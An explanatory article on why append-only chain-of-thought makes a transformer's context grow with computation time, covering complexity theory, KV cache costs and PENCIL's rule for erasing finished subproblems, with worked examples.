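# The memory cost of long chain-of-thought, and schemes that erase finished steps

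## Chain-of-thought, context and the difference between time and memory

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of text fragments, or tokens, and compute the next one. Before answering a hard question, a model usually writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. These tokens, called chain-of-thought or a scratchpad, let a network with a fixed number of layers carry out long computations. Ordinarily, every token stays in memory until the answer is complete, even if the model will never need it again, so memory use grows with the length of the computation. Researchers have tried to reduce it with rules that delete finished steps, summaries, sliding windows and separate workspaces for subproblems.

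### How a transformer produces a token

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard transformer design. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting sequence of vectors then goes through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position.

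Attention is the part of a layer that carries information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position in view, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive weights that add up to one. The update is the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

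In a model that generates text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

A model's context is the tokens it can attend to when it produces the next one, and the context window is the maximum length of that context. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a window of 256,000 tokens as an example. Because a token cannot attend to later ones, its keys and values never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Each token adds an entry to the cache in every layer, and the next section calculates how many bytes this takes.

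### Why one pass is a bounded number of steps

The hardware can compute all positions within a layer at the same time, but it has to compute the layers one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore performs about 80 rounds of computation, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt only adds parallel work to each round.

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups *n* times. Following the swaps one by one takes *n* rounds. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps, then keeps combining the results, and needs about log *n* rounds. Nobody has found a method of reasonable size that needs only a fixed number of rounds however many swaps there are, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

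Theorists make the limit precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta show that a transformer without chain-of-thought can recognise only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with order log *n* bits of precision for an input of length *n*. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. If the precision is a constant number of bits, the transformer can recognise only problems in AC⁰, which is defined like TC⁰ but without majority gates.

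### Tokens in place of layers

Chain-of-thought overcomes the limit because each token the model writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Each new token allows another pass through all the layers, so extra tokens take the place of extra layers. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, and then each token depends only on the previous position and one more swap.

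How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. The theorems that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey give a fairly complete answer for a decoder (a transformer that generates text) of fixed depth, with precision of order log *n*:

| Intermediate tokens on an input of length *n* | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| none, or of order log *n* | only problems in TC⁰ |
| of order *n* | every linear-time function, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
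| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| no limit | anything that a Turing machine can compute |

The results in the linear and polynomial rows assume an idealised attention that averages over the positions with the highest score and ignores all others. They also describe what some setting of the weights can do, and training may not find that setting.

In the constructions behind the table, the transformer imitates a machine that writes on a tape by emitting one or a few tokens for each step. These tokens record the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so when it needs the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up all past movements to find the head's position, looks for the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and takes the symbol written then. That step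 may be arbitrarily far back, so an old token can be the only record of a symbol the machine still needs, even though most old tokens record symbols that later steps have overwritten.

A looped transformer gets its extra steps by applying the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden vectors, without writing any tokens in between. Each pass overwrites the vectors from the previous pass. A later section covers how much memory this takes.

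### Time and space

The machine with the tape is the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At every step it reads the symbol under its head and follows a fixed table that determines which symbol to write there, which state to enter, and whether to move one cell left or right or stay put. Its time *t* on an input is the number of steps before it halts, and its space *s* is the number of tape cells it uses.

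Conventions for *s* differ slightly. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) includes the cells that hold the input, so *s* is never smaller than the input. Researchers who study very small memories count only the working cells.

A computation can take many steps and still need little memory. Someone who adds 7 to a running total a million times, using a pencil and an eraser, needs room only for a carry, a tally of the additions, and the total, which never exceeds seven digits. All of this fits in a corner of a page. Without the eraser, the same additions give the same answer, but every total stays on the paper, and the totals alone come to more than 6.8 million digits. (Multiplication would be quicker here, but many procedures have no known shortcut.) Ordinary chain-of-thought is append-only, like the arithmetic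 without an eraser, because no written token ever leaves the context.

A machine's time and memory limit each other. A head moves at most one cell per step, so a machine cannot use many more cells than it takes steps, apart from those that hold its input. In the other direction, memory limits the number of configurations, which are combinations of internal state, head position and tape contents. A machine with one tape, *s* cells, *q* states and *g* symbols has at most *q* · *s* · *g*ˢ configurations. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier configuration repeats itself forever, so one that halts must do so within that many steps. This bound grows exponentially with *s*. Fifty cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 have more than 10¹⁵ possible contents.

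Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by these resources:

- P: problems that some machine solves in time polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
- PSPACE: problems that some machine solves in polynomial space, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: problems that some machine solves in time exponential in a polynomial of *n*.
- SPACE(*s*): problems that some machine solves in space of order *s*, where *s* is a function of *n*.

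Another class, NP, contains the problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example in its post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But the search needs little memory, because a program can write down one group, check it, erase it and write down the next. The same method works for every problem in NP, so NP lies inside PSPACE.

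### What is proved and what is conjectured

The two inequalities give P ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, and NP lies between P and PSPACE. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, since a machine with substantially more time can solve strictly more problems. At least one of the two inclusions must therefore be strict. Most complexity theorists believe that both are, but no one has proved it for either.

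TC⁰ lies inside LOGSPACE, the class of problems solvable with working memory of order log *n*, and LOGSPACE lies inside P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is unknown whether even TC⁰ and P differ. So the claim that polynomial-length chain-of-thought adds power to a fixed-depth transformer rests, in this setting, on a widely held conjecture. Without chain-of-thought, such a transformer cannot solve everything in PSPACE, because LOGSPACE is provably smaller than PSPACE.

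Whether P equals PSPACE is still an open question in early December 2026, although AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory that autumn. In May 2025, Quanta Magazine (2025) described the relation between the two classes as one of the central questions of the field. A proof that P equals PSPACE would also show that P equals NP, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP remained unsolved.

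P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker claim than P ≠ NP, so it could be proved without settling P versus NP. None of the autumn's best-known results proves it. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

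Experts disagree about how soon anyone will prove that P ≠ PSPACE. After the November results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", and such a proof would also separate P from PSPACE. Fortnow expects to see no proof in a lifetime, "by man or machine".

More is known about finer comparisons of time and memory, and *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reviews the main steps. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that a machine can redo any computation of *t* steps in space of order *t*/log *t*, and Ryan Williams later reduced this to √(*t* log *t*). For a million steps, ignoring constants, this cuts the space from about 50,000 cells to about 4,500. Williams's result implies that some problems solvable in space *n* need close to *n*² steps. For machines that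 toss coins, Ben Daniel's own bound is *t*/√(log *t*), a much smaller saving.

These theorems apply to every computation, even one that originally used a lot of memory. But their methods save memory by recomputing intermediate results when they are needed again, which can increase the running time enormously. This makes them a poor fit for a language model, which has to do more computation for every token it generates. Erasing finished steps works better on some problems because it reduces memory use while keeping the number of steps about the same.

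### The question for models that write their steps

For a model with chain-of-thought, time corresponds to trace length, the total number of tokens the model generates, including any it later erases. Space corresponds to peak context length, the largest number of tokens in the context at once. In append-only chain-of-thought, the two are nearly equal because every generated token stays in the context. Brösamle and Eckstein compare several constructions that simulate a Turing machine with append-only chain-of-thought, and in all of them the context grows at least in proportion to *t*.

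This affects which problems a model can solve. If the context window is polynomial in the input length, an append-only model can write only polynomially many tokens, which confines it to P. A model that could clear and reuse the window might run for exponentially many steps in the same memory, and its ceiling would be PSPACE. Whether it could then solve problems that the append-only model can't depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ. The memory saved on problems inside P does not depend on that conjecture. It is the difference between *t* and *s*, which can be very large, as the example of the million additions shows.

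A scheme that deletes tokens must keep everything that later steps depend on. The standard simulation finds the contents of the tape by searching its own history, so deleting the wrong token loses a symbol that the machine still needs. The model must also avoid generating vastly more tokens than it would without deletion. The question is whether a model that writes its steps can use memory in proportion to *s* rather than *t*.

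## What it costs to keep every step in the context

In the standard proof that chain-of-thought can carry out long computations, memory use grows with the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine and writes exactly one token per machine step. If the machine takes *t* steps on an input of *n* symbols, the context ends with *n* + *t* tokens, plus one for each symbol of the answer.

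### One token per machine step

As outlined in the previous section, each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and its movement. There are only finitely many such combinations, so a finite vocabulary is enough. The transformer must then recover the symbol under the head from these records.

The transformer starts with the position of the machine's head. One attention head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier steps and averages their movements, counting a move right as +1 and a move left as −1. After *i* steps, this average is *h*/*i*, where *h* is the cell the machine has reached. The transformer computes 1/*i* in a similar way.

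Next it must find the last step at which the machine was on cell *h*. This is awkward, because at an earlier step *j*, with the machine on cell *k*, the stored value was *k*/*j*, and fractions with different denominators are hard to compare. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Picture an arrow from the origin to the point (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*). It points in the same direction as an arrow to (*h*, 1), and after rescaling only the direction is left, so the step count drops out. The dot product of two rescaled arrows is

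(*hk* + 1) / √((*h*² + 1)(*k*² + 1)),

which equals 1 when *h* = *k* and is smaller otherwise. The machine may have visited the cell many times, so the keys also contain a term that favours later steps. Attention then picks out the latest visit and returns the symbol written there, or a blank if there was no visit. A feed-forward network applies the machine's rule table to the state and the symbol, and the model emits the next token.

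Besides idealised attention and logarithmic precision, the proof assumes that positions attend only to earlier positions and not to themselves, that layer normalisation can be applied to a chosen part of a vector, and that *t* is at most polynomial in *n*.

The idealised attention matters here because, by the formula above, the scores for cells 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, too little for ordinary softmax attention to separate them. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that softmax would need weights that grow polynomially with the context length, and that rounding can break such constructions in short contexts even with 32-bit numbers. Their own construction stores positions in binary and works with softmax up to any time bound fixed in advance, but the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of that bound. A longer context therefore needs a somewhat larger network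 as well as more memory.

### A counter with twenty cells

A machine has 20 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. It starts at zero and adds one until every cell holds a 1, which takes 1,048,575 additions. Half of them change a single digit, but others carry across many cells, and the head then has to move back to the lowest cell. The machine changes 2,097,130 digits in total. If the lowest cell is marked so that the machine can recognise it, the whole run takes about 2.6 million steps.

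A Turing machine that runs a 20-cell counter needs to store only those cells, its internal state and the head's position. Append-only chain-of-thought needs 2.6 million tokens for the same run, about ten times a 256,000-token context window. Each extra cell doubles the number of tokens, so a 30-cell counter would need about 2.7 billion.

At any moment, at most 20 of these tokens, the last one written for each cell, can still supply a symbol to a later step. Deleting the others would still break the simulation, because it computes the head's position by averaging all past movements. A scheme that erases steps must therefore store the head's position another way, such as by writing it into the text. The sample chain that Brösamle and Eckstein print contains head positions as binary digits.

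### What fits in a context of a given length

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on the time a Turing machine needs to simulate the transformer. The machine can keep all the keys and values on its tapes and scan through them for each new token. That takes *n* + *t* passes over at most *n* + *t* entries, so the total time is of order (*n* + *t*)², up to logarithmic factors.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) restate both results in terms of context length. If the context length *S* is at least the length of the input, an append-only model can solve every problem that takes time of order *S*, but none that needs more than roughly *S*² time. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a model with a context of polynomial length can solve only problems in P.

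A value between *S* and *S*² is possible because a token can do more work than a machine step. For example, a Turing machine may have to read every bit of an *n*-bit string in turn to check whether it contains a 0, while a single attention head can do this without any chain-of-thought.

This raises the possibility that chains could be much shorter than the computations they replace. For some problems they can't be. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position. They proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for four problems:

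- parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of 1s
- multiplication
- finding a median
- reachability, which asks whether a path connects two points in a graph

If a chain grows more slowly than the input, a small share of the input symbols can be fixed so that the attention heads attend only to those symbols. Neither the chain nor the answer then depends on the rest of the input. But the parity of a string changes whenever any one of the remaining bits flips, so a chain this short cannot compute it. The same argument covers every problem that a finite-state machine can solve. In this model, each of them needs either no chain at all or one whose length is at least linear in the input length.

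This theorem does not apply to ordinary transformers, because their heads can average over many positions. Theorists have built transformers that compute parity with no chain, but training rarely produces them. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that listed the running parity after every *k*-th bit. The models succeeded only when *k* was about 3 or less, so the chain could shrink to about a third of its full length but not much further. Two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains that grew at least linearly with input length.

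These bounds apply to trace length and don't determine how much of the trace has to stay in memory. In the usual chain of thought for parity, each token depends only on the previous token and one bit of the input.

### Bytes and arithmetic

On real hardware, the cost of a long context is mostly the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

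The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. Four query heads share each key-value head, which makes the cache four times smaller than if each query head had its own. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 131,072 bytes in the cache. The model's weights take up about 16 GB.

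| Tokens in the context | KV cache | Query–key comparisons so far, per query head |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 0.5 million |
| 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 537 million |
| 131,072 (the model's full window) | 17 GB | 8.6 billion |
| 2.6 million (the 20-cell counter) | 344 GB | 3.4 trillion |

The last row is hypothetical, since the model can't accept a context that long. The 20 tokens that still matter would take up 2.6 MB.

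The second row is realistic. *SkipKV* (Tian, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model may generate over 32,000 tokens on one complex maths problem. The cache for one such trace is about a quarter the size of the weights. But a server normally handles several requests at once, and each needs its own cache, though they share the weights. For ten of these traces, *SkipKV* puts the cache at about 2.5 times the size of the weights, in line with the formula.

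Amiri and colleagues cite a report from early 2025 of chains that reached millions of tokens for a single task. Such totals can include many separate attempts, each with its own context, so no single context was necessarily that long.

Cache memory grows in proportion to the length of the trace, but the computation for attention grows roughly with its square. The *i*-th token is compared with *i* keys, including its own, so a context of *N* tokens takes *N*(*N* + 1)/2 comparisons per query head. If *n* of the tokens are the prompt and the model generates *k* more, the generated tokens account for *k*(2*n* + *k* + 1)/2 of those comparisons.

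The rest of the network does the same amount of work for every token, so attention takes most of the computation only once the context is long enough. In this model, applying the weights takes about 15 billion arithmetic operations per generated token, and attention takes about 524,000 for each token in the context, so the two are equal at just under 30,000 tokens. The chip also has to read the whole cache from memory for every token it generates. According to Tian and colleagues, memory limits the speed of generation.

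If the context is capped, total attention work grows only in proportion to the length of the trace. If the counter could run in a context of 100 tokens, its 2.6 million tokens would take at most 262 million comparisons per query head, about 13,000 times fewer than in the table.

### How much memory a computation really needs

The counter is an extreme case, chosen for its small memory. For an arbitrary computation of *t* steps, the best general guarantees are those from the previous section. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved in the 1970s that space of order *t*/log *t* is enough, and Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that order √(*t* log *t*) is enough.

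Both proofs divide the run into blocks of *b* steps. Within one block the machine can touch only a short stretch of each tape. To replay a block, a program needs the state and head positions from the end of the previous block, and the contents of the stretches that the block touches. The contents of each stretch come from the last earlier block that changed it, unless the machine has never visited that stretch. Drawing an arrow from each block to the blocks that need its results gives a graph of the whole computation.

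Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant used this graph to play a game with pebbles. A pebble on a block means that its result is in memory. Removing the pebble frees the space, but the program has to compute the result again if a later block needs it. They found a way to play that never uses many pebbles at once.

Williams unfolds the graph into a tree, with the last block at the root and each block's children being the blocks it depends on. A block that many others depend on appears many times in the tree, and the program recomputes it each time. The obvious way to evaluate the tree holds a result of size *b* at each of about *t*/*b* levels, which adds up to about *t* and so saves no memory. Williams instead uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses a single workspace of size *b* at every level and stores only about log *b* extra bits per level. The total is of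 order *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*, which is smallest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*).

The price is time. For a million steps, ignoring constants, a block has about 4,500 steps and the tree about 220 levels. Even with only two children per node, a full tree of that height has more than 10⁶⁶ leaves. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives a variant of the simulation with a running time of 2 to a power of order √*t*. For a million steps that is roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. (The variant also borrows a second memory full of other data, which it may scramble as long as it restores everything at the end.)

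Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a model that replaces old steps with summaries can simulate a machine in a context proportional to the memory the machine uses. Applied to Williams's low-memory machine, their theorem implies that any problem a multitape Turing machine solves in *t* steps can be solved by a chain of thought whose context stays within the order of the input length plus √(*t* log *t*). The full trace would be astronomically long, so the result only establishes what is possible in principle.

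Williams's theorem also doesn't let anyone compress an arbitrary chain. A Turing machine needs about *T*² steps to run a transformer that writes *T* tokens, if *T* is at least the length of the input. The theorem gives a memory bound of about the square root of the number of steps, or *T*, so it saves no memory unless the problem has a faster algorithm.

Another obstacle is that attention can jump to any position in the context, whereas Williams's theorem is about machines whose heads move one cell at a time. Williams could extend it to random access only for programs that can easily calculate in advance which memory locations each step will use. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced further extensions beyond multitape machines, made with Danil Sibgatullin.

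The other obstacle is randomness. Ben Daniel notes that when a simulation recomputes part of a randomised run, it must reuse the same coin tosses. Models usually sample their tokens from a probability distribution, so a model that recomputed an erased passage would have to reproduce its earlier choices.

### Where erasing gains little

The benefit of erasing finished steps depends on how far *s* falls below *t* for the procedure the model follows. The context also has to hold any input the model still needs to read. Yang, Srebro and Li make this point about their own scheme, which solves subproblems in separate contexts. If the task is to find one fact in a long document, the document fills the context, and erasing reasoning steps hardly helps.

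Parity is similar. The input has *n* bits and the chain about *n* tokens, so erasing all but the chain's latest token cuts the context from about 2*n* to *n*. The same goes for any problem a finite-state machine can solve, because Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer solves it with a chain of only *n* + 1 tokens. More generally, if an algorithm runs in linear time and needs its whole input throughout, *s* and *t* are both proportional to *n*, and erasing can save no more than a constant factor.

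Some procedures also have to keep most of what they write. A sieve that finds all the primes up to *n* keeps a mark for every number and takes only slightly more than *n* steps, so it can erase very little of its work.

Both *t* and *s* are properties of the algorithm, not of the problem it solves, so a better algorithm can shorten a trace without any erasing. A recent example is OpenAI's algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. For *n* variables and clauses of fixed size, Computational Complexity gives its running time as 2 to a power of order *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), times a polynomial. The saving over exponential time only becomes large for enormous formulas.

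Backtracking search benefits most from erasing. It tries a value for one variable, explores everything that follows from that choice, and then tries the other value. Once it has finished a branch, it needs only the result. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) reports the difference for ten-variable logical formulas that are true only if they hold for both values of certain variables. The longest context was 151,661 tokens with every step kept, and 649 when the model erased finished branches.

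## The rule that erases a finished subproblem and keeps its answer

PENCIL cut the longest context in that comparison from 151,661 tokens to 649. It adds one operation to ordinary chain-of-thought. When the model finishes a subproblem, a program deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the answer.

Yang and colleagues keep the standard transformer and add three special tokens to its vocabulary. The model writes [CALL] to open a subproblem, [SEP] when the working is done, and [RETURN] after the answer. The program then applies this reduction rule, which is a fixed rule for rewriting the context:

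C [CALL] T [SEP] A [RETURN] ⇒ C A

T is the working (the "thoughts"), A is the answer, and C is all the earlier text, including the prompt. C can hold text that is unrelated to the current subproblem but needed for a later one. The rule deletes T and the three markers, so A directly follows C.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up word problem that asks for the total number of toys in three blue party bags with 5 toys each and two red ones with 4 each. The model opens a call for the blue bags, multiplies 3 by 5, writes [SEP], states that the blue bags hold 15 toys, and writes [RETURN]. The rule then erases the multiplication and keeps the statement. After a second call for the red bags, the context holds the question and two short statements, and the model only has to add 15 and 8.

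### Why there is only one match

The context often contains several [CALL]s, and the program has to know which of them belongs to the newest [RETURN]. Yang and colleagues settle this by restricting what each part may contain:

- C may contain any tokens, including all three markers.
- T may not contain [CALL].
- A may not contain [SEP] or [RETURN].

The program tries the rule after every new token, so a match can only appear when the newest token is [RETURN]. A contains no [SEP], so the [SEP] in the pattern must be the last one in the context. T contains no [CALL], so the [CALL] must be the last one before that [SEP]. The program can therefore find the only possible match by scanning backwards from the end. If T could contain [CALL], the rule could also match from an outer [CALL] and erase work the model hasn't finished. If nothing matches, the context stays as it is.

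Generation then proceeds in rounds. The model writes until it reaches a [RETURN] that completes the pattern, the program shortens the context, and the model continues from the shortened text as if it were a new prompt. A run with *r* reductions has *r* + 1 rounds, and the last round ends with an end-of-text token.

The program has no learned parts. The model has to learn where to put the markers and what to write in A. If it leaves something out of A that a later step needs, that step has to work it out again.

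### Rewriting and function calls

AI Singapore's *Empowering LLMs to Think Deeper by Erasing Thoughts* (2025), a reposted article by one of PENCIL's designers, traces the idea to two older ones. One is term rewriting, which computes by replacing parts of an expression according to fixed patterns until it reaches a final form. For example, 5 × 4 replaces (2 + 3) × 4, and then 20 replaces 5 × 4. Automated theorem provers and functional programming languages work this way.

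The other is the function call. When a program calls a function, the computer sets aside a block of memory, called a stack frame, for the function's local variables. When the function returns, the computer frees the block and passes the result back to the caller. If that function calls another, the second frame goes on top of the first, and the computer always frees the newest frame first. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), which combines PENCIL's rule with an external memory, describes the process as simulating such a call stack.

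Unlike a function, which normally can't read its caller's local variables, a PENCIL model can attend to all of C while it works on a subproblem. It therefore doesn't have to copy the question into each call, but C takes up room in the context window the whole time. In the recursive models that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026, the calling context is suspended, and the model can't see it until the call returns.

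### A formula with two variables

A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is a logical formula in which each variable carries either ∃ ("for some value") or ∀ ("for both values"). Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P equals PSPACE. The following small example is cut down from one that Yang and colleagues presented in a talk in May 2025:

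∃*x* ∀*y*: (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ (¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Both clauses hold exactly when *x* and *y* differ, so the question is whether some value of *x* differs from both values of *y*. The answer is clearly no, but a search has to try the cases.

For simplicity, each quantifier, clause, marker, trial value, clause check and answer counts as one token, so the formula takes 4 tokens. Real traces are wordier. In the table, 0 means false, 1 means true, and c1 and c2 are the two clauses. The lengths include the formula, although the table doesn't repeat it.

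| Moment | Context after the formula | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 9 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 [CALL] y=0 [CALL] c1=0 [SEP] false [RETURN] | 13 |
| reduced | [CALL] x=0 [CALL] y=0 false | 9 |
| Round 2, 3 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 [CALL] y=0 false [SEP] false [RETURN] | 12 |
| reduced | [CALL] x=0 false | 7 |
| Round 3, 9 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 [CALL] y=0 [CALL] c1=1 c2=1 [SEP] true [RETURN] | 16 |
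| reduced | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 [CALL] y=0 true | 11 |
| Round 4, 7 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 [CALL] y=0 true y=1 [CALL] c1=1 c2=0 [SEP] false [RETURN] | 18 |
| reduced | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 [CALL] y=0 true y=1 false | 13 |
| Round 5, 3 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 [CALL] y=0 true y=1 false [SEP] false [RETURN] | 16 |
| reduced | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 false | 9 |
| Round 6, 3 new tokens | [CALL] x=0 false x=1 false [SEP] false [RETURN] | 12 |
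| reduced | false | 5 |

In round 1 the model tries *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, and the first clause fails. The formula must hold for both values of *y*, so this failure rules out *x* = 0, and in round 2 the model writes that *x* = 0 fails without trying *y* = 1. In rounds 3 and 4 it tries *x* = 1, which works for *y* = 0 but not for *y* = 1. It writes in round 5 that *x* = 1 fails, and in round 6 that the whole formula is false. In round 7 it writes only the end-of-text token.

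The trace is 34 tokens long, or 35 with the end-of-text token. The context peaks at 18 tokens, at the end of round 4. Append-only chain-of-thought with the same 34 tokens would finish with a context of 38 tokens.

### A path instead of a tree

With two variables the saving is modest. Each further variable roughly doubles the trace but adds only a few tokens to the context.

In the worst case, for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, the model tries every combination of values and checks every clause each time. One set of checks takes *m* + 4 tokens, including the markers and the answer. A call that tries both values of a variable contains two complete calls from the level below, plus 6 tokens of its own. The full trace is therefore 2ⁿ(*m* + 10) − 6 tokens long.

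The context never holds both copies. By the time the model tries the second value of a variable, the first attempt has shrunk to its answer, so each level contributes at most 4 tokens: a [CALL], the first value, its answer and the second value. With the formula itself and the current checks, the peak is 5*n* + 2*m* + 4. For *n* = *m* = 2 that gives the 18 tokens in the table above. For formulas with twice as many clauses as variables, the two quantities grow like this:

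| Variables | Trace length | Peak context length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 634 | 49 |
| 10 | 30,714 | 94 |
| 20 | 52 million | 184 |
| 30 | 75 billion | 274 |

The choices form a tree. The context holds the path from the root to the model's current position, plus a one-word answer for each branch the model has finished along that path. But the model still has to generate all 75 billion tokens for 30 variables.

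Yang and colleagues also used PENCIL for 3-SAT, where every variable is quantified with ∃ and every clause has three parts. The saving was smaller. With ten variables, the longest context fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. Their traces follow DPLL, a standard search algorithm that simplifies the formula after each choice and immediately fixes any variable whose value is forced, so the full trace is shorter to begin with. The model also writes out the simplified formula at the start of each call. A ten-variable formula had about 43 clauses, or some 400 symbols, and the context has to hold a copy for every open call, each smaller than the last.

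Yang and colleagues give the context length as order *n*, the depth of the search tree. With a copy of the formula at every level, the number of tokens can grow more like *n*². That is still polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than an exponentially long trace.

### Nested calls

The search works because C may contain [CALL]s that have no [RETURN] yet. The number of these open calls is the nesting depth. At the end of round 4 the depth is three, with one call open for *x*, one for *y* and one for the clause checks. Each [RETURN] closes only the innermost open call, and the others stay in the context until their own answers are ready.

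Nesting keeps the context short only if each answer is much shorter than the working it replaces. In a QBF, every subproblem has a one-word answer. But if a subproblem's answer is a long list, the whole list stays in C, and the lists accumulate over repeated calls.

### When the answer is another call

Sometimes the purpose of a stretch of working is to turn a problem into an easier one. The model could open a nested call for the easier problem, but then the harder version would stay in the context until the end, although nothing needs it any more. PENCIL avoids this by allowing [CALL] inside A. If A is [CALL] T′, the rule becomes

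C [CALL] T [SEP] [CALL] T′ [RETURN] ⇒ C [CALL] T′

A new call, which already contains T′, replaces the old one. The depth of nesting stays the same however often the model does this. Programmers call this technique tail recursion. When a function's last step is to call another function, the computer can reuse the first function's frame instead of adding a second.

Yang and colleagues apply this rule to Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about a row of houses. Each house has its own colour, nationality, pet and so on, and the solver must work out who owns the fish from a list of clues. The model keeps a table of what is still possible for each house and goes through the clues one at a time, each in its own call. Each call's answer is a short list of changes to the table.

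One printed trace has three houses and four clues:

- The fish is immediately to the right of the red house.
- The green house is immediately to the left of the red house.
- The fish is immediately to the right of the Swede.
- The Brit is immediately to the left of the birds.

The first clue rules out the fish for house 1, which has nothing to its left, and red for house 3, which has nothing to its right. After four such calls, the context holds the original table and four lists of changes. The model then writes [SEP], [CALL], a new table with all the changes applied, and [RETURN]. The program deletes the old table and the lists.

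| House | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything possible | blue or green; any nationality; dogs |
| 2 | everything possible | everything possible |
| 3 | everything possible | blue; German; any pet |

The model then guesses that house 1 is green and opens an ordinary nested call to test the guess. It could have deduced this, since house 3 is already blue and no two houses share a colour, but in this trace it goes through the clues only once before it starts guessing. The guess leads to a solution in which the German in house 3 owns the fish. If it had failed, the call would have returned "No Solution" and the model would have gone back to the new table to try blue.

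In the full puzzle, with five houses and five kinds of attribute, the longest context was 151,192 tokens with everything kept. Erasing finished calls cut it to 7,705, and replacing old tables through tail recursion cut it further to 3,335.

Tail recursion also lets PENCIL summarise. T can be any long stretch of working, and T′ a shorter text with everything the model needs to continue. Yang and colleagues use the rule this way in their proof that PENCIL can match a Turing machine in both time and memory, up to constant factors.

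### What a reduction costs

A shorter context makes attention cheaper, but each reduction also creates some extra work.

The KV cache entries for C remain valid, because no token in C attended to anything after it. But the model attended to T while generating A, so beyond the first layer the keys and values for A depend on T. The tokens of A also move to earlier positions when the software erases T. The software therefore has to discard the entries for A and recompute them with only C in front. It can process all the tokens of A in parallel, as it does with a prompt, because the model has already generated them.

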